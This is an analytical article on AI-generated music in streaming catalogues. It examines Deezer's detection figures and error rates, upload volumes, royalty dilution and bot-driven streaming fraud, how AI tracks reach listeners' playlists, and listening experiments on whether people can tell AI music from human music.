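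Deezer claims an error rate of "fewer than" 1 in 10,000, so the corrections at 1 in 10,000 are at the upper end of what its claim allows. The true rate could be half that or a hundredth of it.

False flags are also probably less common among saved songs than across the whole catalogue. Deezer shows its AI labels to users, so if it labelled a well-known singer's hit as AI-generated, the singer, the record company and thousands of fans would notice. Deezer could then correct the label, removing the error from every library that includes the song. Mistakes are more likely to survive on obscure recordings that few people have saved.

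Anonymous piano pieces on popular sleep playlists may be exceptions. Many people could save such a track without anyone knowing enough about the performer to question the label. One falsely flagged piece in 5% of libraries would account for about two percentage points of the 57%, if the people who saved it were otherwise typical. There would have to be quite a few such mistakes for the true figure to be below half.

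False flags can't easily explain the rise since June either. If libraries held 1,000 tracks on both occasions and the detector wrongly flagged 1 track in 10,000, correcting for those errors would lower the June figure from 43% to 37% and the October figure from 57% to 52%, making the increase slightly larger.

### How missed tracks raise the true figure

Missed tracks lower the count, because someone whose only AI-generated song goes undetected is counted as having none. At Deezer's miss rate of 2 in 1,000, finding those tracks would raise the 57% by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the simple calculation.

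If the detector misses more AI-generated tracks than Deezer says, the true share of people with such tracks in their playlists is higher than 57%. It would be about 61% if the detector missed one in ten of these tracks, 65% if it missed one in five, and about 82% if it missed half.

Suno's large share of the market makes the higher figures less likely. Suno produced 94% of the tracks that Tidal had tagged as fully AI-generated. If the same proportion applied to people's libraries and Deezer missed every track from other generators, the true share would be only about 59%. The 94% may be too high, though, since Tidal relies partly on Ircam Amplify. In the test by Liu and colleagues, that detector found all the Suno tracks but missed most of those from Riffusion and Lyria RealTime, so Tidal may have undercounted songs from generators other than Suno.

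Failing to recognise songs from a new Suno version would affect Deezer's count more than missing those from a minor generator. But people build up their libraries over years, so a few weeks of missed detections would affect only a small part of what they have saved. Deezer also has a strong reason to retrain its detector quickly when its largest source of AI music changes.

The count also depends on how the missed tracks are distributed. If someone has ten AI-generated songs from different generators and the detector has an even chance of finding each one, it will almost certainly find at least one, and the person will still be counted. If all ten come from a generator the detector can't recognise, it will miss them all and the person won't be counted. The 61% and 65% estimates depend on the assumptions that AI-generated tracks are spread randomly across libraries and that each is equally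 likely to go undetected.

False flags and missed AI-generated tracks can largely cancel each other out. If each library held 1,000 tracks, and the software wrongly flagged exactly 1 in 10,000 human-made tracks and missed one in ten AI-generated ones, the corrected share of people with AI-generated songs would be about 56%. If Deezer's error rates are right, the 57% figure is nearly unchanged for small libraries but uncertain for very large ones. The more serious doubt is whether those rates, which Deezer measured on tracks it did not name, also apply to the songs people save.

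### Songs that are only partly AI-generated

Deezer doesn't try to count AI-assisted tracks. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that they remain harder to detect and that the new search filter won't apply to them (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*, 2026).

A fully AI-generated recording is easier to test because all of its sound has come through a decoder, so the traces run through the whole track and averaging over several minutes makes them clearer. If a band adds a generated backing vocal to its own playing, only the vocal has these traces. The drummer's cymbals fill much of the same frequency range and may cover the peaks.

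Liu and colleagues included 9,887 tracks that they call human-AI co-creations. Deezer's published method missed 36.8% of these, and Ircam Amplify missed 39.6% of a smaller sample. One of the neural networks missed none, so the tracks did contain detectable traces of AI. But they aren't quite what most people would call AI-assisted. The researchers gave human recordings to a music generator, which remixed them according to suggestions from musicians, so the final audio came out of the generator. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well detectors would handle a song in which a band keeps most of its original recording and adds one synthetic instrument.

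Researchers have begun to treat analysing such mixtures as a separate task. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) concerns stems, the individual parts of a recording such as the voice or drums. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) is about estimating the proportion of a track's stems that AI generated. An ordinary detector's score instead expresses the detector's confidence, which may be poorly calibrated. As Afchar and colleagues point out, a score of 80% doesn't mean that a song is 80% AI.

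Reliable examples of fully AI-generated music are also much easier to collect. A researcher who downloads a song from Suno knows where the sound came from. To label an AI-assisted song, the researcher would have to know how the musicians made it and decide how much help counts. Someone might use AI to find a chord sequence and then record every instrument by hand, which would leave no decoder traces.

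In August 2025, a user commenting on *Deezer just rolled out the world's first AI music tagging system* complained that some songs with self-written lyrics still received the AI label. By Deezer's definition, these labels are correct because the company classifies the recording, not the songwriting.

Human performances that have passed through a neural decoder for some other reason, perhaps during restoration, are more troublesome. The first Deezer network learned to flag such recordings because its synthetic examples were all re-encoded human songs. Dugelay and colleagues warn that labelling music only as "human" or "AI" may unfairly penalise legitimate mixed works, and recommend that people review the results before a service acts on them. Unless Deezer's unpublished layers can distinguish these recordings from generated songs, an old concert tape restored with software that uses a neural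 decoder could be counted as fully AI-generated music.

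## Why AI-generated tracks are uploaded and how they reach playlists

Most fully AI-generated tracks on streaming services have hardly any listeners. People upload so many because a track costs almost nothing to make and deliver, and some uploaders use bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. A small minority of the songs attract a real audience. A person counts towards Deezer's 57% if they have saved just one AI-generated track, so that minority may be enough to explain the figure.

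### From a prompt to the catalogue

To make an AI-generated track, a user types a few words into a music generator, such as "slow piano with rain in the background", and usually has a finished recording within minutes. According to 凤凰网's *从"好歌难产"到"噪音过载" AI重塑音乐产业链隐忧浮现* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, a conventional single in China costs between 50,000 and 150,000 yuan to produce, while a fully AI-generated song costs about 0.1 yuan, or little more than one euro cent.

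Suno generates more than 7 million songs a day, according to the same article. Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day from all generators, so at most a little over 1% of Suno's songs reach Deezer. Most people who use a generator seem to keep the results to themselves or discard them.

To put a song on streaming services, people send the file to a distributor with a title, an artist name and a cover image. Some distributors charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads, so each additional track costs nothing extra to deliver. The services can then add the track to their catalogues automatically, without anyone listening to it.

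Deezer's detector then analyses the track. If it finds traces of a generator, Deezer excludes the track from its recommendations and labels the whole album. According to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the label means that the detector marked one or more tracks on the album, so a labelled album can also contain human-made songs. Deezer's November release refers to "at least one fully AI-generated track", which suggests that Deezer counted its newcomers by marked tracks rather than album labels. Counting by album labels would have included some people who had saved only human-made music.

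### How many tracks Deezer receives

The table shows the daily uploads that Deezer has reported since it began using its detector. The last column is an estimate of human-made uploads, calculated from the previous two columns.

| Month | Fully AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all new tracks | Human-made tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% | about 90,000 |
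| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | almost 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak | unknown |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | unknown |

The January 2026 figures come from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the others from Deezer's own pages. News reports often misdate these figures. Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, dates the 44% to 2025, although Deezer announced it on 20 April 2026. In August 2026, ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026) still gave the 34% from the previous November as the current share. June coverage of Deezer's playlist scanner used an outdated figure of 75,000 a day, and Deezer later put that month's average at 90,000.

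Music Business Worldwide's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* finds that Deezer's total intake grew by some 70% between January 2025 and April 2026. Virtually all of the growth was AI-generated. Musicians were still delivering about as many recordings as before, but these made up a much smaller share of the total.

Deezer announced on 21 July that AI-generated music had passed half of all uploads. The figures are for June, and according to the notes to the release, the share exceeded 50% "on peak days". If human-made uploads were still around 95,000 a day, an average of 90,000 AI-generated tracks would be about 49% of the total, so AI-generated music may have been just short of a majority on an ordinary day in June.

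Daily uploads also seem to have stopped growing, at least for a while. Wendel put them at nearly 90,000 a day in October, the same as Deezer's figure for June. The share of people switching to Deezer with AI-generated songs in their playlists could still rise from 43% to 57%, because even a constant 90,000 uploads a day adds about 2.7 million tracks to the catalogue every month, and people can save older tracks that are still there.

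Deezer's running total is harder to reconcile with its daily figures. Wendel reports that Deezer detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. It had found 13.4 million by the end of 2025, which leaves nearly 29 million for the first eight months of 2026. But even 90,000 a day throughout those eight months would come to only 22 million.

The most likely explanation is that Deezer ran newer versions of its detector over music it already had and found AI-generated tracks it had missed. If it did some of this over the summer, better detection would account for part of the 14-point rise.

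### How little of the listening goes to AI music

Wendel reported in November 2025 that fully AI-generated tracks made up about 0.5% of streams on Deezer. By April 2026 the company put the share at 1% to 3%, and it gave the same range in October. AI-generated tracks therefore account for about half of the new recordings but at most 3% of streams. Most of the AI-generated tracks that Deezer receives are never played there.

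More than a third of songs uploaded to Apple Music are fully AI-generated, but they receive less than 0.5% of the listening. Apple executive Oliver Schusser disclosed both figures, according to the Taiwanese report *AI音樂量暴增但收聽不到0.5% Apple Music年底前強制標註AI生成內容* (ETtoday, 2026). Barmack (2026), in *Apple Music's Big AI Test*, takes the figures as a sign that the songs "aren't landing with consumers".

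Deezer attributes its own low share to keeping AI-generated tracks out of recommendations. That probably helps, but Apple's share is lower still, and Apple did not yet show its AI labels to listeners when ETtoday published the figures in August. Fraud may explain the difference. Deezer found that up to 85% of plays on AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that also holds for 2026, genuine plays of these tracks make up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer, which is close to Apple's figure. It is unclear whether Apple had already removed manipulated plays from its figure.

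Spotify, the largest service by far, has not published what share of its streams goes to AI-generated music. According to Houghton, Spotify told The Guardian that it had removed 75 million "spammy tracks", but spam can also include duplicates and very short recordings made by people. The number therefore can't be used to estimate how many AI tracks are uploaded or how much people listen to them.

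Tencent Music, which runs several of China's biggest music apps, has been similarly vague. Its chief executive, Ross Liang, spoke of "explosive growth" in AI-generated songs on an earnings call in March, according to Caixin's *AI Music Boom Tests Tencent Music's Business Model* (2026). In May he accused competitors of using AI content that infringes copyright "to quickly fill their music libraries", Music Business Worldwide's *If you thought the US music industry was concerned about AI* (2026) reports. He did not say on either occasion what share of streams AI-generated songs account for.

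People have made more than 26 million works with Tencent Music's AI songwriting tool, and these have had over a billion plays, according to 凤凰网. That averages about 40 plays per work since the tool's launch. If a few hits account for most of those plays, as is usual in music, the typical work has had far fewer.

These small shares are compatible with 57% of people having an AI-generated track in their playlists. Suppose someone plays 30 songs a day, or about 11,000 a year. If 0.3% of those plays go to AI-generated tracks, the person hears one about 33 times a year, and saving just one to a playlist is enough to be counted in the 57%.

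In the simple calculation for libraries of 1,000 tracks, 57% of people would have at least one AI-generated track if such tracks made up about 0.08% of saved music. AI-generated tracks could therefore be rarer in people's libraries than in their genuine listening and still produce the 57% figure. But many people would have to be listening to them. If one listener in ten accounted for all of that listening, 57% of listeners could hardly have saved an AI-generated track.

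### How the royalties are divided

Streaming services don't usually pay a fixed price per play. They put part of their income into a royalty pool and share it out. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use what the industry calls a pro rata model, which Michigan Public describes: an artist whose catalogue gets a certain percentage of all streams gets that percentage of the royalties. As a formula,

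payment = pool × (the artist's counted streams ÷ all counted streams).

Suppose a month's pool is €1 million and there are 100 million streams, so each stream is worth one cent. If 1% of the streams are of AI-generated tracks, their uploaders receive €10,000. If 85% of those AI streams are fraudulent and the service excludes them before dividing the money, only 150,000 AI streams remain, and the total number of streams falls to 99.15 million.

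| | All streams count | Fraudulent AI streams excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Counted streams of AI tracks | 1,000,000 | 150,000 |
| All counted streams | 100,000,000 | 99,150,000 |
| Paid to AI uploaders | €10,000 | about €1,513 |
| Paid to everyone else | €990,000 | about €998,487 |

The royalty pool is the same size with or without fraudulent plays, so every euro paid for one comes from other rightsholders. Artists' groups call this dilution. In a February 2026 open letter, "Say No To Suno", several of them complained that AI-generated content "dilutes the royalty pools of legitimate artists".

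Their complaint also covers genuine plays. In the example, the AI tracks that people chose to hear take €1,513 from the pool, or about 0.15% of it. Any new song with listeners reduces everyone else's share in the same way, whoever made it. The groups' stronger complaint about these plays is that the generators were trained on their members' recordings, which is a dispute about copyright rather than about how the pool works.

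The example leaves out the extra weight Deezer gives to some artists' streams and the fraud it also finds on human-made music. If 8% of all streams are fraudulent and the service excludes them all, the AI uploaders get about €1,630, because each remaining stream is worth slightly more.

Most uploaders earn very little. If the million AI streams in the example were spread evenly over 100,000 tracks, each track would earn ten cents in a month before any deductions. An uploader who relies on real listeners needs either a hit or a very large number of tracks. Uploading that many tracks is possible because AI-generated music is cheap to make, and bots make it much more profitable.

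### How bots turn songs into money

A fraudster can open many accounts on a streaming service and have software play his own tracks on them day and night. Suppose an account costs €12 a month and plays one track a minute, or 43,200 plays in 30 days. At a third of a cent per play, it would earn him €144, twelve times the subscription price.

Fraudsters need many songs to avoid notice. A million plays look suspicious on one song by an unknown singer with no fans, but much less so when spread across 10,000 songs at a hundred plays each. Before music generators existed, fraudsters would have had to record, buy or steal those songs.

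The best-known prosecution concerns Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina. AI Musicpreneur, a website about AI and the music business, reports that Smith made $8 million over seven years by having 1,040 automated accounts play AI-generated songs. He delivered all the songs through a legitimate distributor. US prosecutors charged him in September 2024, and he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026.

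The indictment quotes Smith's estimate that each account could play about 636 songs a day. With 1,040 accounts, that is roughly 660,000 plays a day. At half a cent per play, the accounts would earn about $3,300 a day, or $1.2 million a year. Over seven years, that comes close to the $8 million. Much of the scheme ran before Suno and Udio were available to the public. The songs didn't have to be good, because bots would account for nearly all the plays.

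In 2025, Apple took the royalties from about 2 billion manipulated plays and returned them to the pool for artists and record companies, according to ETtoday. That figure covers all music, so it doesn't show how much of the manipulation involved AI.

Deezer's figure of "up to 85%" is the proportion of plays on tracks its detector has marked as AI-generated that its fraud systems have identified as manipulated. Streaming services generally look for signs such as accounts that play music around the clock or large groups of accounts that play the same obscure tracks. Deezer has not published which signs it uses, how often it mistakes devoted fans for bots, or any outside check of the result.

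The phrase "up to" is also ambiguous. It could mean that 85% was the highest value in any month of 2025, in which case the average for the year was lower. At the top of its April release, Deezer gives 85% as the figure for 2025 without "up to", but it keeps the words in the notes. An older sentence in the same notes gives the November 2025 figure, "up to 70%". For the number to rise that much, fraud must have increased sharply at the end of the year, or Deezer must have identified more of it afterwards.

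Deezer concludes from the 85% figure that fraud is evidently the main purpose of uploading AI-generated tracks. But the figure is the share of plays that are fraudulent, so it doesn't establish why most uploaders upload. Suppose there were 1,000 uploaders. If 10 of them used bots to collect 8,500 plays and the other 990 got a total of 1,500 plays from real listeners, 85% of the plays would be fraudulent but only 1% of the uploaders would be committing fraud.

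The real proportion of fraudsters may be much higher, and one fraudster can upload thousands of tracks. But people also upload songs for many other reasons, such as being proud of a song, hoping for a hit, or wanting to see their name on Spotify.

The tracks that Deezer detects as AI-generated also account for a minority of its fraudulent streams. Deezer found that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI-generated tracks had 0.5% of streams that year, as Deezer reported in November, and 85% of those were fraudulent, they accounted for about one fraudulent stream in twenty. With a 3% share of streams, they would account for about a third. But a stream of an AI-generated track is at least ten times as likely to be fraudulent as a stream of any other track.

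Bots matter less for the 57% figure, since a fake play doesn't put a song in a real person's library. But fake accounts could have been counted if someone used Deezer's import tool to give each one a playlist of AI-generated tracks. If 1,000 of the 53,000 newcomers were such accounts, the share among real people would be about 56%. It would take many thousands of them to change the finding, and Deezer is an unattractive target because it labels AI-generated tracks and withholds payment.

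### How the tracks get into people's libraries

Deezer has not published how AI-generated tracks got into the playlists of the 57% of people who have them. It may not know, because an imported list of songs doesn't record whether a person found a song through a search, a friend or a recommendation. The available evidence comes from other sources and consists mostly of individual cases.

Automatic recommendations may help AI-generated songs reach playlists. Streaming services recommend songs partly based on what people with similar tastes play. If many people play both a human-made piano piece and an AI-generated one, the software will tend to suggest the AI-generated piece to others who like the human-made one, even without any information about who or what made the recording.

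Listeners complain about algorithms placing AI-generated music in their playlists. Lee (2026), in *The pushback against AI songs is music to my ears*, calls discovering this a "deeply violating experience". In China, 钛媒体 published *日推里塞满AI音乐，冒犯了谁的听歌自由？* in early December 2026, with a headline that describes daily recommendations stuffed with AI music. Such accounts show that this happens, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often, because they come from people who noticed and objected.

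Spotify told The Guardian that it does not promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. But in late August, Barmack described its plan to keep labelled AI artists out of recommendations as recently announced. People who moved to Deezer in October had built their libraries over years, mostly before any such rule. The rule also depends on Spotify knowing which artists are AI-generated.

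Bots could make recommendations worse. If they play a fraudster's tracks between well-known songs to look like ordinary listeners, the recommendation software may link the tracks to those songs. A service that recognises the fraud later can withhold the royalties, but some real people may already have saved the tracks.

People who save **playlists made by others** can end up with AI-generated songs they didn't choose. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band, reached a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025 before describing itself as a "synthetic music project", according to DW. Some of its songs appeared on popular playlists by anonymous users, including one of Vietnam War-era music. A person who saved that playlist for its Creedence Clearwater Revival songs could have ended up with The Velvet Sundown's songs too.

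Spotify's monthly listener count includes everyone who has played at least one of an artist's tracks in the past 28 days, so someone who heard a single song in the middle of a long playlist counts as much as a fan. A million monthly listeners therefore shows that AI-generated music can reach many people, but not that they liked or saved it.

Companies also run playlists and have a financial reason to fill them with cheap music. A company that owns both a popular sleep playlist and its tracks collects the royalties on every play. AI-generated tracks would suit such a business well, but there is little public evidence of how many of these playlists contain them.

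**Viral songs** are better documented. ArtistDirect reports that an AI-generated song in Sweden got over five million Spotify streams within a few weeks in 2026 and reached the top of the Swedish Top 50. If the average listener played it five times, about a million people heard it, in a country of fewer than eleven million. Some of the plays may have come from abroad or been fraudulent, but a song probably couldn't do so well without many people saving it.

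"Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust reached number one on a US country chart in November 2025, but it is a weaker example than that position suggests because the chart ranks paid downloads. Few people still buy downloads, so a few thousand purchases can be enough to reach the top.

Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, uses Suno to turn her own words into R&B songs, which she releases as an invented singer called Xania Monet. Monet has had gospel and R&B singles in the charts and a record contract that DW values at $3 million. Deezer's detector would probably flag the recordings as AI-generated, even though Jones writes the lyrics. People who save these songs may well know how she makes them and like them anyway.

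A viral AI recording can also lead people to a human one. After an AI cover made a song known, the Chinese comedian Zhao Benshan bought the rights to the original and recorded it himself. His version got more than a million likes within three hours, according to 钛媒体. Someone who looks the song up afterwards could save either version.

A fairly small number of popular songs could account for the whole 57%. If 1% of people had saved each of 84 AI-generated songs, and saving one made a person no more likely to save another, 57% would have at least one. If 5% had saved each song, about 17 songs would be enough. In practice the same fans would save several of them, so more songs would be needed, but still very few compared with the 90,000 tracks that Deezer receives every day. Nearly all of those tracks could be removed without changing the result.

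With background music, by contrast, no single track has to be popular. People play music for sleeping, studying or working without paying much attention to it, and they often save whole playlists of it. Wang Xuan, who heads the composition department at the Communication University of China's music school, told 凤凰网 that AI can most easily replace functional music, such as the accompaniment to short videos, cheap games and serial dramas. Buyers of such music want it fast, cheap and good enough.

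Wang was speaking about music for productions, but a ten-hour sleep playlist has similar requirements. Listeners rarely know the performers' names and aren't looking for a favourite. Most people can't tell whether a track is AI-generated even when they listen for it, so someone half asleep is unlikely to notice. Background music is therefore one of the likelier sources of AI-generated tracks that people don't know they have. No service has published how much of the background music in people's libraries is AI-generated.

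**Releases that pose as human artists** range from invented singers to imitations of real ones. On 7 December 2026, The Guardian reported that a leaked study by one of the three major record companies had found AI-generated tracks with millions of plays and no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. Houghton, summarising the investigation, names Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue as well-known AI acts whose releases can be labelled on one service but not on another. A listener who finds an unlabelled singer with a photograph and several albums has little reason to suspect that the music is AI-generated.

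The leaked study rated Deezer the most consistent of the services at labelling AI-generated tracks. But Deezer acknowledged that uploaders can get tracks past its detector with tools that remove the traces of AI, and it expected a future update to catch the tracks in question. Songs with millions of plays are probably in many libraries, so missing a few of them could lower the 57% figure more than missing thousands of tracks that nobody plays.

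Uploaders who imitate real artists take advantage of an existing audience. A distributor sends the artist's name with the recording, and a streaming service may use that name to choose which artist's page to put it on. If an uploader enters a famous singer's name and nobody catches it, the fake can appear among the singer's own songs, where fans may save it as a new release. Michigan Public reports that the singer SZA complained in March 2026 about AI covers of Olivia Dean, who had only just become successful. Tidal removed more than 65,000 tracks that it suspected of using real artists' names, which suggests that this is common among uploads. But most of those tracks may have had few listeners, and fans of a well-known singer are the people most likely to notice a fake.

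Some newcomers will have saved their own creations. More than 100 million people have used Suno, according to 凤凰网, and anyone who pays a distributor to release a song will probably add it to a playlist and ask friends to do the same. But so few of Suno's songs reach the streaming services that this can explain only a small part of the 57%.

Deezer could narrow down the explanations without knowing what people did on their old services. It has the imported libraries of about 30,000 people with at least one AI-generated track, so it could count the different AI-generated tracks in them. If most of these people had songs from the same few hundred, viral hits and popular invented singers would be the main cause. If the libraries contained tens of thousands of different AI-generated tracks, with few in common, recommendations and background playlists would be more likely. Deezer's detector can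 also identify which generator produced a track, and Deezer could check whether an AI-generated song sits among 300 pieces of sleep music or in a list of someone's favourite songs.

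## What listeners can hear, believe and want

Most streaming users don't think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, and some of them are almost certainly wrong. Listening experiments help explain why: when people hear an AI-generated song next to an unrelated human-made one, they do little better than chance at telling which is which. Deezer's claim that 97% of people can't tell the difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. Most people want labels on AI music, but fewer than half of streaming users would filter it out.

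### Who answered the survey

Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Of these, 6,672 use music streaming services, and the 74% figure refers only to them. Reuters reported that Deezer commissioned the survey. Deezer advertises its own labels for AI-generated music, so it benefits from a finding that people want them.

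Wendel calls the 2026 survey the second edition of a yearly barometer. For the first, Ipsos questioned people aged 18 to 65 online between 6 and 10 October 2025, using quotas so that respondents resembled each country's population. The second edition covers the same countries and the same number of people, so Ipsos probably used a similar method. Quotas keep groups such as young men from being overrepresented, but the sample still includes only people who agreed to take surveys online.

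Schwarzkopp reports that 1,000 of the respondents were in Germany. If the other countries had similar numbers of respondents and Ipsos didn't adjust for population, the Netherlands counts about as much in the overall figures as the United States, which has nearly twenty times as many people.

For a random sample of 6,672 people, the margin of error on the 74% would be about one percentage point. The wording of the question could affect the figure far more. Wendel writes at the top of the release that 74% "don't think they have" fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but writes further down that the same people "thought that their playlists were free from" it. Someone who doesn't know whether they have any fits the first description but not the second.

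Many people choose "not sure" when they can. In the 2025 survey, 25% of streaming users were uncertain whether their service had ever recommended fully AI-generated music to them, and 58% believed it never had. If the 74% includes uncertain people, fewer listeners hold a firm belief about their playlists than Deezer's comparison implies.

### How many listeners are mistaken

Suppose the 74% and the 57% described the same 100 streaming users, so that 74 thought they had no AI-generated music and 57 had some. Even if the other 26 all had some, 31 people would have AI-generated music while thinking they had none. That number could be as high as 57, if everyone with AI-generated music thought they had none. If people's beliefs were unrelated to what was in their playlists, it would be about 42.

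But the two figures describe different people. To find the minimum share of the survey's streaming users who are mistaken, one would need to know what share of them have AI-generated tracks and subtract 26 percentage points. If people with such tracks are twice as likely as others to switch to Deezer, about 40% of all users have them, and at least 14% are mistaken. If 26% or fewer have them, it is mathematically possible that nobody is mistaken.

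There is very probably a gap between what listeners think is in their playlists and what they have saved, though its size is unknown. If there were no gap, nearly everyone with an AI-generated track would know or suspect they had one, which is hard to believe given how poorly people identify such tracks in experiments.

Detector errors could also explain some of the apparent mistakes. A listener who says she has no AI-generated music is right if her only flagged track was flagged in error. And if most people in the 57% have only one flagged track, as in the simple calculation, a typical apparently mistaken listener is wrong about one song among hundreds.

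### The test that 97% of people failed

Ipsos began the 2025 survey by playing respondents three tracks, two fully AI-generated and one recorded by humans, and asking which were fully AI-generated. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) describes the tracks as rock music and says the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Deezer announced that 97% of people "couldn't tell the difference".

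O'Brien explained in The Verge article *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that respondents had to classify all three tracks correctly to pass. This makes listeners look worse than they are. If every respondent could classify 80% of tracks correctly, about 49% would still get at least one of the three wrong and be counted as unable to tell AI music from human music.

The scoring still doesn't explain a pass rate of 3%. If everyone had tossed a coin for each track, 12.5% would have passed, or about 1,125 of the 9,000 respondents, but only about 270 did. With so many people, chance can't explain the difference, so something led respondents to answer wrongly more often than if they had tossed coins.

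They may simply have tended to answer "human". Let q be the probability that a listener calls a track AI-generated, whatever it really is. To pass, the listener has to say "AI" for both AI-generated tracks and "human" for the other one, so the chance of passing is

q × q × (1 − q).

This equals 3% if q is about 0.19, meaning that people called about one track in five AI-generated. It also equals 3% if q is about 0.97, but it seems less likely that people called nearly every track AI-generated. If q is 0.19, about 40% of the individual answers would be right.

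O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person passed, and 43% of the individual answers were correct. That is close to 40%, but ten people are far too few to confirm the explanation.

A single misleading track could have the same effect. If half the respondents were right about each of two tracks but only 12% were right about the third, about 3% would get all three right. Several of O'Brien's listeners said one song was real because it seemed so terrible and so obviously AI-generated that they suspected a trap. The share of correct answers for each track would show which explanation is better.

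Three rock recordings can't represent AI-generated music in general either. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) points out that such tests use only a small part of what a generator can produce, and that researchers have no standard method for them. The pass rate might have been 10% or 30% with three other songs.

The test showed only that 97% of respondents got at least one of three particular rock tracks wrong, but the result has become a general statement about human hearing. BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* reported that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference, although some of that 3% must have guessed. Deezer repeated the 97% figure in October 2026 when it announced its search filter.

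### What other listening experiments found

Smaller tests give better evidence of what people can hear. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played people pairs of songs, one made with Suno and one by an independent artist. The researchers took the Suno songs from users' Reddit posts instead of making their own, and the human songs from a 2019 collection that predates Suno.

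Each person judged two random pairs of songs and two pairs of songs that sounded alike. The researchers kept the answers of 308 people who had recognised Beethoven's Fifth Symphony in a final check and didn't know any of the other songs. This probably removed careless listeners, so the general public might do worse.

When listeners picked one song of a pair as the AI-generated one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is not significantly better than guessing. For similar pairs they were right 66% of the time, and 75% if the songs had lyrics. Listeners could also answer that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't tell. They did so in 43% of cases, and none of these answers was correct, because every pair contained exactly one AI-generated song. Only about 34% of all answers named the right song.

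An AI-generated song is probably easier to identify when it's paired with a similar song, because fewer differences distract the listener. If both songs are slow rock ballads, an odd voice stands out more than it does between a ballad and a hip-hop track. Listeners' comments most often mentioned vocals and lyrics. A mixed playlist is more like the random pairs, and people who play one usually aren't trying to find the AI-generated songs. Instrumental sleep music also lacks the voice that might reveal it's AI-generated.

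The Suno songs in this experiment were from February 2025 or earlier, so people might do worse on songs from newer versions of Suno if those sound more human.

In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications*, Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri (2025) used only four one-minute instrumental pieces. These formed a calm pair and an upbeat pair, each with one AI-generated and one human-composed piece. Of the roughly 50 people asked to tell which was which, 56.9% were right about the upbeat pair but only 13.7% about the calm pair. Four in five thought the calm human piece was AI-generated.

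As in Deezer's test, people did worse than guessing because they agreed on a wrong answer. The human composer used digital instruments and followed the same brief as Suno, for soft piano and ambient synthesizers, so the piece may have matched people's idea of AI music. Another calm piece could have produced a very different result. The composer worked for Myndstream, a wellness music company that also employs one of the two researchers.

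Musical training doesn't seem to help reliably. In the experiment by Figueiredo and colleagues, people who had played an instrument for more than ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of a correct answer as people who had played for less than a year. Formal musical education gave no such advantage. Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found no benefit from musical experience.

Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people to judge whether 18 short melodies were AI-generated, human-composed, or AI-generated and then revised by a composer. Listeners correctly identified 45.3% of the human melodies, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and were close to chance on the rest. The melodies came from a small generator trained on one composer's work, so they had none of the voices, instruments or production that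 might reveal a Suno song as AI-generated.

Familiarity with AI music is more promising, though the evidence is mixed too. Figueiredo and colleagues found that people who knew music generators had about 2.4 times the odds of being right, but Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri found that people with an average amount of AI experience did worse than others. If familiarity helps, some listeners will get better at recognising AI-generated songs as they hear more of them, unless generators improve faster.

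### How a label changes the rating

Many people rate a song lower if they think it is AI-generated. Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, asked 178 people to rate excerpts from a set of 76 tracks, all made with Suno or Stable Audio. They told one group that the music was AI-generated and another that it came from film soundtracks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the soundtrack group gave an average rating of 3.18 and the AI group gave 2.88.

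The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for people's attitudes to AI, personality and musical tastes. The label may still have had an effect. The estimated difference was 0.21 points, about two thirds of the original, but the study had too few people to rule out chance. The choice of generator mattered more, since people rated Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's.

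He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 listener studies and found that AI labels had no consistent effect. In one study, 120 people rated piano performances lower when they believed an AI was playing, although the audio was identical. In another, 64 people rated AI-generated pop songs, and the label did not lower ratings overall. An AI label seems to lower listeners' opinions of classical music more than of electronic music, perhaps because people already associate electronic music with machines.

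A label can also affect what people imagine while they listen. In He and Sun's *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, 300 people heard four pieces by composers such as Beethoven and Ravel and four by the AI program AIVA. The listeners imagined fewer stories when they believed a piece was by AI, whether or not it was.

Lecamwasam and Ray Chaudhuri swapped the labels for some of their listeners. The AI-generated calm piece was preferred by 41% of listeners who saw correct labels and 72% of those who saw reversed ones. Among listeners who saw no labels, 69% preferred it, and nearly all of that 69% thought a human had composed it.

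People often like AI-generated music that they believe to be human-made. Stammer and colleagues found that, among AI-generated tracks, how human a track sounded to people correlated strongly with how much they liked it. Chang and Jing found a similar pattern among their AI-generated melodies. Either could cause the other, since listeners may assume that a good song must be by a person.

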